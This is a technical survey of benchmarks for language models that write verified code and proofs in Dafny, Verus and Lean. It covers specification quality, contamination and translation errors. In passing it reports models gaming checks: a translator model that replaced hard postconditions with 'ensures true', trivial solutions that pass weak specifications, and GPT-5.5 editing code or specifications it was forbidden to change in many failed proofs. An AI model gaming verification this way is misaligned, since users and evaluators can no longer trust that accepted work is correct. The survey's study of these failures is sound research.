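The resulting files average 954 lines, including 498 lines of specification. Tasks in Verus-Bench, the AutoVerus suite, average 52 lines, including eight of specification. The proofs also differ, with loop invariants making up 64% of the proof lines in Verus-Bench but less than 2% in VeruSAGE-Bench, because the systems contain few loops. The systems' developers relied much more on lemmas, which break a long proof into parts. AutoVerus was designed largely around loop invariants, and with OpenAI's o4-mini it solved only 20% of the new tasks.

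For Lean, Xin, Chen and colleagues built *VeriSoftBench* from 500 theorems in 23 repositories, on subjects such as compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols. They accepted a theorem only if its proof and the proofs of all the lemmas it used were complete. The theorem also had to use at least one definition from its own project and be too hard for Lean's standard automation to prove alone. They then chose a sample of the qualifying theorems that varied in subject, proof length and number of dependencies.

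The average theorem in VeriSoftBench depends, directly or indirectly, on about 38 definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in its project, compared with three in Verina. Of the features Xin and colleagues examined, the best predictor of failure was the length of the longest chain of dependencies, in which each definition relies on the next.

### How much of the project the model sees

In VeruSAGE-Bench, models worked as coding agents that could run Verus repeatedly. Success rates ranged from 17% for o4-mini to 94% for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in November 2025. On VeriSoftBench, Opus 4.5 solved only 31.2%, and the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, solved 41.0%.

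The two suites tested models under different conditions, so the difference does not show that Lean projects are three times as hard. Xin and colleagues allowed eight attempts with up to three rounds of repair each, whereas the agents in VeruSAGE-Bench decided when to stop. The suites also give the model different parts of the surrounding project, and tests within each suite show how much this affects the results.

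| Tasks | Model | With more help | With less help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 from VeruSAGE-Bench | Claude Opus 4.5 | 92% with the developers' lemma statements | 87% without them |
| 460 from VeruSAGE-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% with the developers' lemma statements | 57% without them |
| 500 from VeriSoftBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% with only the relevant code from other files | 34.8% with the whole repository |
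| 100 from VeriSoftBench | Gemini 3 Pro | 65% with earlier lemma statements from the same file | 41% without them |

A lemma statement helps even when its proof is missing, because it shows how an expert divided up the problem. VeruSAGE-Bench normally includes lemma statements. On the tasks from Anvil's controller, the hardest group, Opus 4.5 solved 83% with them. It solved only 41% of the versions without them, at an average cost of $96 per task. VeriSoftBench normally withholds lemmas that appear in the same file as the theorem, which probably explains part of its lower scores.

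In the third row, "relevant" means the definitions and lemmas that the human proof used, so selecting them required already having the proof. Giving the model the whole repository is closer to ordinary work, but two repositories were too large for any model to read in full. For these, Xin and colleagues put the relevant code in first and filled the remaining space with other code. The model therefore always had the definitions it needed, so 34.8% may overstate how well it would do if it had to search the project itself.

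Searching can be a large part of the difficulty. *KVerus* (Liu and Wei, 2026) tested a tool that gives a model information about the structure of a Verus project. The tool solved 51.0% of the tasks in three suites whose code depended on other files, while repeated prompting without the tool solved 4.5%. On three single-file suites, the tool solved 80.2%.

Yang and colleagues also ran Sonnet 4.5 on five tasks inside the projects the tasks came from. It solved four, at about twice the usual cost. On the fifth, which it had solved when the task was in a single file, it used up its token allowance after an hour and more than $40. Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate, but the costs help explain why they put each task into one file.

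### Are published specifications better?

When a function in a benchmark task comes from a verified system, other functions in that system call it, and their proofs rely on its postconditions. If a postcondition leaves out something a caller needs, the caller's proof fails and the developers are likely to notice.

A standalone exercise has no such check. Loughridge and colleagues print a binary search from DafnyBench that looks for `x` in a sorted array. With the result renamed, its postconditions are:

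```dafny
ensures 0 <= pos < a.Length ==> a[pos] == x
ensures pos == -1 ==> forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] != x
```

The first line covers results that are valid positions, and the second covers −1. Nothing rules out other results, so a model given this specification for vericoding could pass with a method that always returns −2.

Experts also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a file from the Atmosphere operating system in which ten of the 13 lemmas had no proof. The model flagged five lemmas as needing different specifications, and human experts agreed. One of the five lemmas stated that removing the first element of a sequence leaves no equal element, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. A false lemma like this cannot be proved, so restricting a benchmark to finished proofs keeps such errors out.

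That restriction also makes the benchmark easier, because it leaves out whatever people have not managed to prove. Yang and colleagues found 25 other functions in Atmosphere with unfinished proofs, of which 8 had no proof and 17 had a partial one. Sonnet 4.5 completed 23 of the 25, but in 16 cases it started from the partial human proof. Without that help it would have completed 13 (52%), compared with 83% of the Atmosphere tasks in the benchmark. The sample is small, but it suggests that finished proofs are easier for models than the ones people have put off.

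### The costs of using public code

The most serious drawback is that the answers are public too. A program taken from GitHub was online with its complete proof before the benchmark existed, whereas Misu and colleagues produced Dafny proofs that were new at the time when they translated MBPP exercises. *Toward Automated Contamination free Dafny Benchmark Generation* (2026) criticises Dafny benchmarks for relying on such public programs. Loughridge and colleagues ask that nobody test a model on DafnyBench after training it on the repositories they list, and Xin and colleagues say they cannot rule out that commercial models trained on the repositories they used. Of the eight systems in VeruSAGE-Bench, only Atmosphere was still private when Yang and colleagues began their tests.

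Some of the DafnyBench files lack a proper description of what the program should do, so a reader cannot easily tell whether the specification matches what the author intended. Most of their source repositories had no licence, and a few were no longer available under their original names when Loughridge and colleagues checked. By contrast, all eight projects in VeruSAGE-Bench have open-source licences, and every task file keeps its copyright notice.

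The suites built from large systems also depend heavily on a few projects. NRKernel, which verifies an operating system's page table, and Atmosphere supply 43% of the tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench. Four of VeriSoftBench's 23 repositories supply 48% of its tasks. Results vary widely between projects. Sonnet 4.5 solved every task from three of the groups in VeruSAGE-Bench but only 37% of those from Anvil's controller. In VeriSoftBench, giving each repository equal weight raises Gemini 3 Pro's score from about 40% to 49%.

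This makes the published margins of error easy to misread. Yang and colleagues give Opus 4.5's score as 94%, plus or minus 1.6 percentage points. They calculated the margin by resampling the 849 tasks, so it measures how much the score might change with other tasks from the same eight systems. It doesn't cover how much the score might change on a new system, which could be as easy as the logic library or as hard as the controller.

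*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that these eight systems are almost all the open-source systems verified with Verus, and that together they have fewer than 200,000 lines of code. Anyone who wants to train a model on real Verus proofs has to draw on the same small supply. That paper used three of the eight systems for training, which left only five for testing.

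## Writing and translating tasks with the help of models

Until 2025, the largest verification suites had fewer than 1,000 tasks, and most of those tasks came from programs that someone had already verified. A vericoding task needs much less preparation because the builder only has to supply a specification that compiles, with gaps for everything else. Language models can write such specifications in bulk from ordinary coding exercises, or translate them from one verification language to another. Two suites were built this way in 2025: FVAPPS, with 4,715 tasks, in February, and the vericoding benchmark, with 12,504, in September.

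Each DafnyBench task has a finished proof, which shows that at least one program meets the specification. Without a proof, a specification may compile even though no program can satisfy it, or even though a useless program can.

### Theorems made from unit tests

In *Proving the Coding Interview*, Dougherty and Mehta (2025) built FVAPPS from APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python puzzles like those in job interviews. Each puzzle has a description and unit tests, each of which gives the correct output for one input. Models translated the puzzles into Lean and generalised the tests into theorems about all inputs, with `sorry` in place of the proofs. FVAPPS has 4,715 samples, of which 1,083 went through further curation and quality control.

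A generalised test often describes one property of the right answer without pinning the answer down. *CLEVER* (2025), the paper behind the Lean benchmark of that name, prints an example in which the program must find the fewest coins that will win every voter's vote. The sample has four theorems:

- The answer is never negative.
- It never exceeds the sum of all the voters' prices.
- It is zero if the first number listed for every voter is zero.
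- It is zero for one particular voter.

None of them covers a case in which some money has to be spent, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies all four.

Dougherty and Mehta tested two models on the 406 theorems from 100 random samples. Anthropic's Sonnet proved 30% of them and Google's Gemini 18%. A sample has about four theorems on average, so the share of samples with every theorem proved could be much lower. Bursuc and colleagues added 4,006 FVAPPS tasks to the vericoding benchmark but reported the results separately, because their weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. The benchmark's 27% success rate for Lean excludes these tasks, although they make up 63% of the usable Lean tasks.

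### The sources of the vericoding benchmark

The vericoding benchmark paper first appeared in September 2025. Bursuc and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, with Ionel Chiosa as first author. In the 2025 version, 10,868 of the 12,504 specifications passed the compiling, formatting and quality checks.

| Source | Original material | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
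|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVAPPS | Lean tasks from APPS's training puzzles | 0 | 0 | 4,006 |
| APPS | Python puzzles from the test split | 677 | 536 | 676 |
| NumPy, "triple" format | Documentation of a Python mathematics library | 603 | 581 | 603 |
| DafnyBench | Verified Dafny programs | 443 | 440 | 440 |
| Verified Cogen | Verus programs from JetBrains Research | 172 | 172 | 172 |
| Verina | Lean tasks | 157 | 156 | 189 |
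| HumanEval | Python problems, with CLEVER's Lean version | 162 | 161 | 161 |
| BigNum | Dafny tasks that Bursuc and colleagues wrote | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| NumPy, "simple" format | Documentation of the same library | 58 | 58 | 59 |
| **Total that passed** | | **2,334** | **2,166** | **6,368** |

When a source already had formal specifications, as DafnyBench did, Bursuc and colleagues kept them and removed the code and proofs. The Python puzzles and the NumPy documentation had none, so formal specifications had to be written first. Models then translated tasks from every source except FVAPPS into the remaining languages.

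Models wrote 883 Dafny specifications for APPS puzzles, of which 677 passed the checks. The same number then went into translation for Verus and for Lean, which suggests that the translations started from the Dafny specifications that passed. If so, a mistake in the Dafny version could have reached both of the others. Bursuc and colleagues also release, in a separate folder, the specifications that do not compile, for researchers who want to repair them.

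### What counts as a new task

A table caption in the paper describes 6,174 of the specifications as "new or translated from other benchmarks", which is more accurate than the abstract's "new unseen problems". Each language version counts separately, so a DafnyBench program translated into Verus and Lean adds two new tasks.

Based on the paper's counts, about 1,700 of the 6,174 tasks are translations of DafnyBench, Verified Cogen, Verina and HumanEval tasks. The other 4,472 come from APPS, NumPy and BigNum and cover at most 1,670 different problems, because most problems appear in three versions. Nearly all of these problems also began as public text, either Python puzzles with published solutions or pages of NumPy documentation. Only the 62 BigNum tasks were written from scratch, and they are different combinations of 13 functions.

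"New" therefore means the formal specification in that language was new when the benchmark appeared. A model's training data may still include the problem, its Python solution, or a verified version in another language.

### Translating, compiling and repairing

The translation procedure handles one specification at a time:

1. A script divides the source file into tagged parts, such as the description, the helper definitions, the specification and the gap for code.
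2. A model translates these parts into the target language.
3. The target language's own tool checks the result. If it reports errors, the model receives them along with its earlier attempts and tries again, up to a fixed limit.
4. A model acting as a judge compares the translation with its source and looks for lost or changed preconditions, postconditions and invariants.

For Python sources, Bursuc and colleagues extended the procedure with what they call a generator-vs-judge game.

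Writing and translating tasks with models costs far less than expert labour. Translating the 172 Verified Cogen tasks from Verus to Lean took 1.1 million tokens, or about 6,400 per task, and succeeded for 99.4% of them. Misu and colleagues spent more than four hours on each of their hand-written Dafny programs, although that time included the proofs.

The judge is needed because the compiler accepts many translations that do not preserve the original's meaning. A model stuck on a difficult postcondition can replace it with `ensures true`, and the file will compile. The judge looks for such shortcuts but does not catch them all. In one APPS task, the Dafny specification used two functions to split the input into lines and words but never defined them. The Verus translation made both functions return the word "dummy" for any input. It also replaced a long input validity check with `true`.

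Bursuc and colleagues also inspected samples by hand. Of the solved tasks they checked, roughly 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% were poor translations. An automatic quality score flags 150 of the 440 Verus tasks from DafnyBench for using ghost types, which exist only for verification. It also detects near-duplicates for 42% of the Dafny tasks from DafnyBench, compared with 1% of those from APPS.

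### Adding binary numbers in Lean and Verus

One BigNum task shows what translation can change even when it goes well. The task is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits, with the lowest digit first, so the list 0, 1, 1 stands for 6. Bursuc and colleagues wrote the original in Dafny. This is the Lean version with the names changed:

```lean
def isBits (a : List Int) : Prop :=
  ∀ k, k < a.length → (a[k]? = some 0 ∨ a[k]? = some 1)

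def value (a : List Int) : Nat :=
  match a with
  | [] => 0
  | d :: rest => d.toNat + 2 * value rest

def add (a b : List Int) : List Int := sorry

theorem add_correct (a b : List Int)
    (ha : isBits a) (hb : isBits b) :
    isBits (add a b) ∧
    value (add a b) = value a + value b := by sorry
```

The first definition states that every entry in a list is 0 or 1, and the second computes the number the list represents. The model must replace the first `sorry` with a program and the second `sorry` with a proof. The theorem requires the program's result to be a list of binary digits whose value is the sum of the two inputs' values.

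The Verus version states the same requirement for Rust code:

```rust
spec fn is_bits(a: Seq<i8>) -> bool {
    forall|k: int| 0 <= k < a.len() ==>
        (a[k] == 0 || a[k] == 1)
}

spec fn value(a: Seq<i8>) -> int
    decreases a.len()
{
    if a.len() == 0 { 0 }
    else { a[0] + 2 * value(a.subrange(1, a.len() as int)) }
}

fn add(a: &Vec<i8>, b: &Vec<i8>) -> (sum: Vec<i8>)
    requires is_bits(a@) && is_bits(b@)
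    ensures
        is_bits(sum@),
        value(sum@) == value(a@) + value(b@)
{
    assume(false); unreached()
}
```

Here the model replaces the last line of code. The symbol `@` turns a Rust vector into the mathematical sequence of its elements, which the specification can describe.

The main difference is the type of the digits. Lean's `Int` has no upper limit, while Rust's `i8` holds only integers from −128 to 127. The Verus program therefore needs a proof that no addition leaves that range. The proof relies on the precondition that every digit is 0 or 1, which means two digits and a carry add up to at most 3. If digits could be as large as 100, adding two of them could overflow in Rust but not in Lean.

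The number types also affect which algorithms a model can use. In Lean, `value` is an ordinary function that a program can call, so a model could convert both lists to numbers, add them and write the sum back in binary. It would only have to prove that the last conversion is correct. In Verus, `value` exists only in the specification and returns an unbounded integer that executable code cannot use. Rust's largest built-in integer has 128 bits and the lists can be longer than that, so the natural solution is to add digit by digit and carry. The specification also sets no limit on the lists' lengths, so Verus would reject a program that computed `a.len() + 1` to reserve space, because that sum might overflow.

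Integer overflow is a more serious problem, which BigNum avoids because its individual digits are small. The hexagonal-number method in the MBPP set returns `n * (2 * n - 1)` and has no upper limit on `n`. With Rust's 32-bit integers, the result overflows once `n` exceeds 32,768. A translator then has to choose a wider type or add a precondition that limits `n`, and adding the precondition makes the Verus task narrower than the Dafny one.

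At least one of the nine models solved 30 of the 62 BigNum tasks in Dafny, 8 in Lean and 3 in Verus. Machine integers probably explain part of the low Verus result. Bursuc and colleagues found that some Verus specifications no longer matched the Dafny originals, so the results are not strictly comparable.

### AlgoVeri: the same contract in three languages

Zhao and colleagues built AlgoVeri partly in response to this problem. They compare its specifications with the vericoding benchmark's on a standard exercise, where the task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of an array. For the array 3, 1, 2, the answer is 2, because the subsequence 1, 2 is increasing and the whole array is not.

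In one task from the vericoding benchmark, the Lean version requires the correct length, but the Dafny and Verus versions require only a result between 0 and the length of the array, so a program that always returns 0 passes. The Lean version is laid out like a task from Verina, so the real postcondition was probably lost when the task was translated into Dafny and Verus. On a task like this, a higher success rate in Dafny is not evidence that Dafny is easier than Lean.

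In AlgoVeri, all three versions of the longest increasing subsequence task require that some increasing subsequence has the returned length and that none is longer. Experts in formal methods wrote the specifications by hand, aligned them across the languages and reviewed them. Zhao and colleagues preferred this to checking the specifications with test cases, because tests can try only finitely many values, while a specification may quantify over infinitely many.

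The 77 tasks include heaps, red-black trees, shortest paths and Gaussian elimination. Many depend on properties of a whole data structure. In the maximum-flow task, for example, the model must prove that a valid flow with the returned value exists and that no valid flow has a higher value.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model solved, again without the answers that a second model rejected.

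| Model | Attempts | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | One run of 8 rounds | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | One run of 15 rounds | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | One run of 15 rounds | 30% | 6% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One run of 15 rounds | 14% | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Ten runs of 15 rounds | 29% | 10% | 14% |

Dafny also leads on this benchmark, where the specifications match, so weak translations cannot fully explain its lead in the vericoding benchmark. But with only 77 tasks, each task counts for 1.3 percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

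Error messages helped some models much more than others. Gemini-3 Flash nearly tripled its Dafny score over 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, stopped improving after about three rounds and gained more from starting over than from more feedback. All the models did worst on advanced data structures and graph algorithms.

### VeriContest: growing a suite from hand-written seeds

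Experts can write 77 specifications in three languages, but writing them for a thousand problems would be slow. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) used both experts and a coding agent to build *VeriContest*. It covers only Verus and takes its problems from the competitive-programming sites LeetCode and Codeforces. Each task has a specification, a Rust solution that the original site accepts, and a complete Verus proof.

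Four experts first wrote the specifications, code and proofs for 91 seed problems by hand. They turned this work into reusable lemmas, advice on syntax, proof templates and an index of example proofs. An agent running GPT-5.3-Codex then used this material to draft all three parts for further problems.

If the agent could not verify a problem within 20 minutes, an expert gave it feedback or finished the proof. If another 20 minutes were not enough, the team dropped the problem. At least two experts then reviewed each problem, which took about seven minutes on average. They checked that the specification described the problem completely and did not require a particular algorithm. Reviews and tests together led to corrections in 132 specifications.

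| Stage | LeetCode | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| Problems screened | 3,106 | 548 |
| Excluded before any attempt | 2,153 | 141 |
| Not verified within the time limit | 231 | 123 |
| Accepted | 722 | 284 |

Most of the problems excluded early needed features that Verus does not support, such as floating-point numbers, or complicated data structures such as priority queues. Among the problems that failed later, the largest group required a proof that a greedy or dynamic-programming method finds the best answer. The selection therefore favours easier problems. Hard problems make up 24% of LeetCode's pool but only 8% of the LeetCode problems in VeriContest. Using GPT-4 similarly skewed the MBPP set towards easier problems, though VeriContest could include harder ones because experts could step in.

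The first version of VeriContest, published in May 2026, had 946 problems in its main set. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest scores on this version. The model wrote correct plain code for 92.18% of the problems, but a correct specification, program and proof together for only 5.29%. The November 2026 version has 1,006 problems, and its results show the same gap. In the table, every model has one attempt per problem.

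| Model | Code from description | Specification from description | Proof for given code | All three from description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.84% | 17.30% | 13.52% | 3.48% |

If the three steps failed independently, GPT-5.5's separate rates would multiply to an end-to-end rate of 7.7%, close to the 6.76% it achieved. Its large lead on specifications calls for some caution because another OpenAI model drafted most of the reference specifications. Xie and colleagues grade by meaning rather than wording, but two related models may still make similar choices about which inputs to allow.

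Writing code was also harder from a formal specification alone. GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 77.44% of the problems, 20 percentage points lower than with the ordinary description. Models often copied unbounded types such as `int` from the specification into the executable code, where Verus does not allow them.

Many failures came from syntax errors or forbidden edits rather than faulty reasoning. Syntax errors accounted for 72% of GPT-5.5's unsuccessful specifications, and in 36% of its failed proofs, the model changed code or a specification that it was not allowed to change. Error messages let a model correct such mistakes. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5's proof score rose from 14.5% after one round of repair to 48.5% after ten.

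### Moving VeriContest into Lean

Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic translated the September 2026 version of VeriContest into Lean. This version had 1,007 problems, including 61 outside the main set. An automatic translator restated 768 of the specifications, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 restated the other 239.

VeriContest includes test cases, which allowed a stricter check than a model's opinion. Serbanuta and colleagues wrote the new specifications as executable Rust and ran them on correct and deliberately wrong outputs. The 658 specifications that could complete this check all accepted every correct output and rejected every wrong one. An agent compared the remaining 349 with the originals and found none that was wrong or weaker than its original. However, 178 of these had no usable tests, and the agent appears to have reviewed only 40 of them, so the result for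 the other 138 seems to be inferred from that sample.

They also translated the Rust programs, preserving the limits on machine integers. In the resulting Lean code, each arithmetic operation can fail, and a proof must show that no overflow occurs. In the BigNum task, by contrast, the Lean version uses unbounded integers, which cannot overflow. On 19,555 test cases from 105 problems, the Lean programs gave the same outputs as the Rust ones. For 27 problems, they had to change how the code or specification represented its data, for example by storing text as bytes.

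Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,007 problems in about 35 hours for $1,792. Its agents could run Lean freely and submit each proof up to 40 times, so the result is not directly comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.82% from single attempts. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten attempts.

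## When a specification says too little or gives away the answer

Claude Opus 5.5 proved that the programs for all 1,007 VeriContest problems met their specifications. If a specification doesn't describe the original problem correctly, the program may still not solve that problem. A specification can allow wrong answers or rule out right ones. Even one that describes the right answers exactly can make a poor task if it reveals the algorithm.

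### Soundness and completeness

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the first two faults using input-output pairs. For a method that returns the largest element of an array, the input [5, 3, 7] with the output 7 is a correct pair, and the same input with the output 5 is incorrect. A specification accepts a pair if the output satisfies the postcondition. It also accepts every pair whose input violates the precondition, because the postcondition applies only to inputs that satisfy the precondition.

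A specification is sound if every input-output pair it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts every correct pair. An unsound specification is weak, since a program can satisfy it and still give wrong answers. An incomplete one rejects some programs that do what the description asks.

If a trusted reference specification exists, Wang and colleagues compare the specification under test with it clause by clause. In the table, P and Q are the precondition and postcondition under test, and P₀ and Q₀ are those of the reference.

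| Implication | What a counterexample would show | Property at risk |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The precondition excludes an input that the reference allows | Soundness |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The postcondition allows an output that the reference forbids | Soundness |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The precondition allows an input that the reference excludes | Completeness |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The postcondition forbids an output that the reference allows | Completeness |

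The first two implications together guarantee soundness, and the last two guarantee completeness. Wang and colleagues give the example of a method called `min_sublist`, which should return a shortest list from a collection. A generated specification required the result to have the minimum length but did not require it to come from the collection. The program verified against this specification, but the second implication fails because the specification accepts [9] for a collection containing [1, 2] and [3].

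A precondition that is too strict can weaken a specification, as in the first row of the table. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives an example in Java, where a method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A model wrote a precondition that excludes characters such as `+` and `~`, so the specification doesn't cover them. The postcondition is also weak. It doesn't constrain the result for capital letters, and for lowercase letters it requires only that the result be some capital letter, so `a` could become `Q`. The Java verifier OpenJML reported no errors.

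Researchers use "soundness" and "completeness" inconsistently. *Spec-Harness* uses "completeness" to mean ruling out invalid behaviour, which is what "soundness" means here. Both properties are different from the soundness of a verifier.

### Five specifications for one method

This specification for finding the largest element is both sound and complete:

```dafny
method FindLargest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
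  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall p :: 0 <= p < a.Length ==> a[p] <= m
  ensures exists p :: 0 <= p < a.Length && m == a[p]
```

Without the first `ensures` line, the result only has to be an element of the array, so `m := a[0]` passes. Removing the second line instead would also weaken the specification, but the program would still need a loop to find a number at least as large as every element. A weak specification can therefore still require a substantial proof.

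Replacing `a[p] <= m` with `a[p] < m` creates a contradiction, because `m` must then be larger than every element and equal to one of them. No program can return such a number, and Dafny by default rejects programs that might run forever. The specification counts as sound only because no output satisfies it for a non-empty array.

Contradictory preconditions have the opposite effect. If we add `requires a.Length == 0` to the original specification, no array meets both preconditions. Dafny assumes both when it checks the body, which is equivalent to `assume false`, so `m := 0` passes.

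The last version defines the right answer by computing it:

```dafny
function Largest(s: seq<int>): int
  requires |s| > 0
{
  if |s| == 1 then s[0]
  else
    var rest := Largest(s[1..]);
    if s[0] > rest then s[0] else rest
}

method FindLargest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures m == Largest(a[..])
{
  m := Largest(a[..]);
}
```

Programs can call ordinary Dafny functions, so the one-line body is enough. This is specification leakage, where the specification gives away the implementation.

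| Specification | Sound | Complete | What an accepted answer proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | The program returns the maximum, and the model found an algorithm and a proof |
| First postcondition missing | No | Yes | The program returns some element of the array |
| Contradictory postconditions | Yes | No | The model found a loophole, or the verifier has a bug |
| Contradictory preconditions | No | Yes | Nothing about the result |
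| Algorithm restated | Yes | Yes | The program returns the maximum, but the model may only have copied it |

A specification can also be possible to meet but too strict, if it excludes some of the task's right answers. Suppose the description asks for the position of a largest element, but the specification requires the first such position. Dafny would then reject a program that returns the last one, although the description allows it.

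Dafny's acceptance of a method does not show whether the specification is weak, strong or correct. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all three kinds of postcondition for the same method in different attempts, and that Dafny verified the method body every time.

### Weak specifications in the vericoding benchmark

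Some of the successes that Bursuc and colleagues report depend on weak specifications. One task is to compute the convolution of two arrays, which combines them through sums of products. The Lean specification requires only that the result have the right length, so a list of zeros of that length passes.

Another task, from CLEVER, asks for the distinct elements of a list in sorted order. The specification requires the result to be sorted. Its only other condition is that a number x is in the result if and only if x is in the input and occurs exactly once in the result. A model wrote a program that always returns the empty list. This satisfies the condition because the empty list contains no numbers, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every x. The program would fail the example input and expected output given in the task file.

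To find out how common such cases were, Bursuc and colleagues read five randomly chosen successful outputs for each language and source. The figures of roughly 9% with weak specifications and another 15% with poor translations come from this inspection. In Dafny, apart from trivial solutions to weak specifications, they found nothing worse than redundant lemmas. Verus had many weak specifications, which they attribute to translation, and some of the weak Lean specifications came from the original sources.

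The benchmark has eight sources in Dafny, eight in Verus and nine in Lean, so the sample contained at most 125 outputs, and 9% of 125 is about 11. Even with a simple random sample of that size, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 15%.

The sample was not a simple random one either, because each group of tasks supplied up to five outputs regardless of its size. Models solved only three of the BigNum tasks in Verus but about 320 of those in the larger NumPy set. Bursuc and colleagues do not mention weighting the results to correct for this imbalance.

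The inspection also covered only solved tasks. Weak specifications are usually easier to satisfy, so they are probably more common among these tasks than in the benchmark as a whole. Impossible specifications could not appear in the sample. The paper gives no percentages by language, so readers cannot use the inspection to correct the separate success rates for Dafny, Verus and Lean.

Bursuc and colleagues argue that the flawed specifications "still make perfectly valid vericoding tasks", although not the tasks they had intended. That is reasonable if the score measures only whether a model can satisfy a formal statement. But these tasks don't help someone who wants to know how often models write a correct convolution, or to compare two languages when the same task has different requirements in each.

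### When the model writes the specification

The problem is worse when a model writes both the specification and the program, because it can make its own task easier. In an extreme case, Vempaty and colleagues reran an earlier Dafny method with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote ten programs for each of 164 HumanEval problems. Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but most of those accepted had no postcondition, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a predicate or function in the separate specification.

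The 1.9% comes from a check that Vempaty and colleagues call the ensures-binding gate. It applies to systems that put the specification and the implementation in different files. A specification file might define a predicate `MaxCorrect`, which is true only of the largest element. If the method's postconditions don't include `MaxCorrect`, Dafny doesn't check the result against it.

The gate checks for this missing link by listing the names used in the method's `ensures` clauses. The method passes if at least one name refers to a predicate or function declared in the specification file. The check takes less than ten milliseconds per component because it only scans the text and doesn't try to prove anything.

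Vempaty and colleagues warn that a postcondition can fail this check and still be meaningful. The correct specification of `FindLargest` would fail because it states both conditions directly, without naming a predicate. A worthless specification can also pass. If `MaxCorrect` is true of any non-negative number, a method that returns 0 for the array 5, 3, 7 satisfies it, and the gate accepts the method. The 1.9% therefore does not estimate how many specifications were good.

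The pattern was similar on two other sets of Python problems:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs written | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs that pass the gate | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The example in the prompt explains much of this, because it has no postcondition and instead uses `expect` statements to compare results with known answers. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and tests them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues used only one model and did not try other prompts, so they cannot separate the effect of the prompt from that of the model.

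Most of the programs worked anyway. On HumanEval, 92.6% of them passed the ordinary tests and 77.4%, or 1,270 programs, passed a stricter set. Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, so at least 355 of those must have failed the stricter tests.

The pass rate on the ordinary HumanEval tests was 14 percentage points lower for programs with a postcondition than for those without one. Only 86 programs had a postcondition, and they may have been for harder problems, so the difference does not show that writing postconditions makes code worse.

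Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which rejects any component that fails the gate. On a Rust version of MBPP, 124 of the system's 1,080 fully verified programs (11.5%) still failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode part of VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 verified programs (14.8%) failed. Weak specifications could have caused these failures, but so could mistakes in the tests or in translating Dafny to Rust.

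Weak postconditions can look sensible. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) describes a programming problem about pairs of numbers whose greatest common divisor is 1. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote a specification that required only that at least one number be odd, so it accepts 3 and 6, whose greatest common divisor is 3.

Wang and colleagues studied generated specifications on a larger scale, with 13,716 Verus files for 762 tasks. They checked each specification for trivial conditions, tested it on example inputs and outputs, and compared it with a reference. Of the files that Verus accepted, only 42.3% passed all three checks.

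The other 57.7% are not necessarily wrong. The comparison flags any case where Verus fails to prove one of the four implications, even if that implication is true. The two postconditions may also differ only on inputs that the preconditions exclude. Sometimes the reference is wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 references their screening had selected and judged 36 probably defective.

### Errors in hand-written references

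People wrote and reviewed CLEVER's reference specifications by hand, but many still contained errors. For *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three AI agents on all 161 CLEVER problems and found errors in 80 of the reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

In 48 of the 80 cases, the error came from how a condition was written in Lean. The most common mistake, in 15 problems, was to write "and" where the specification needed "if". For a problem that asks for the largest element of a list, the intended condition might be "if the list is not empty, the result is its maximum". With "and" instead, no result can satisfy the condition when the list is empty. CLEVER requires a proof that covers every input, so the task is impossible.

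Missing parentheses caused errors in another 12 problems. Suppose a specification of the maximum contains this condition for every number x:

```lean
m ∈ xs ∧ x ∈ xs → x ≤ m
```

The writer may have meant that `m` is in the list and that every `x` in the list is at most `m`. But Lean groups the first two parts, so the specification only requires `x` to be at most `m` when both are in the list. Any `m` outside the list satisfies this automatically, so the specification accepts 0 as the maximum of 5, 3, 7. This mistake makes the specification too weak, rather than impossible to meet like the first one.

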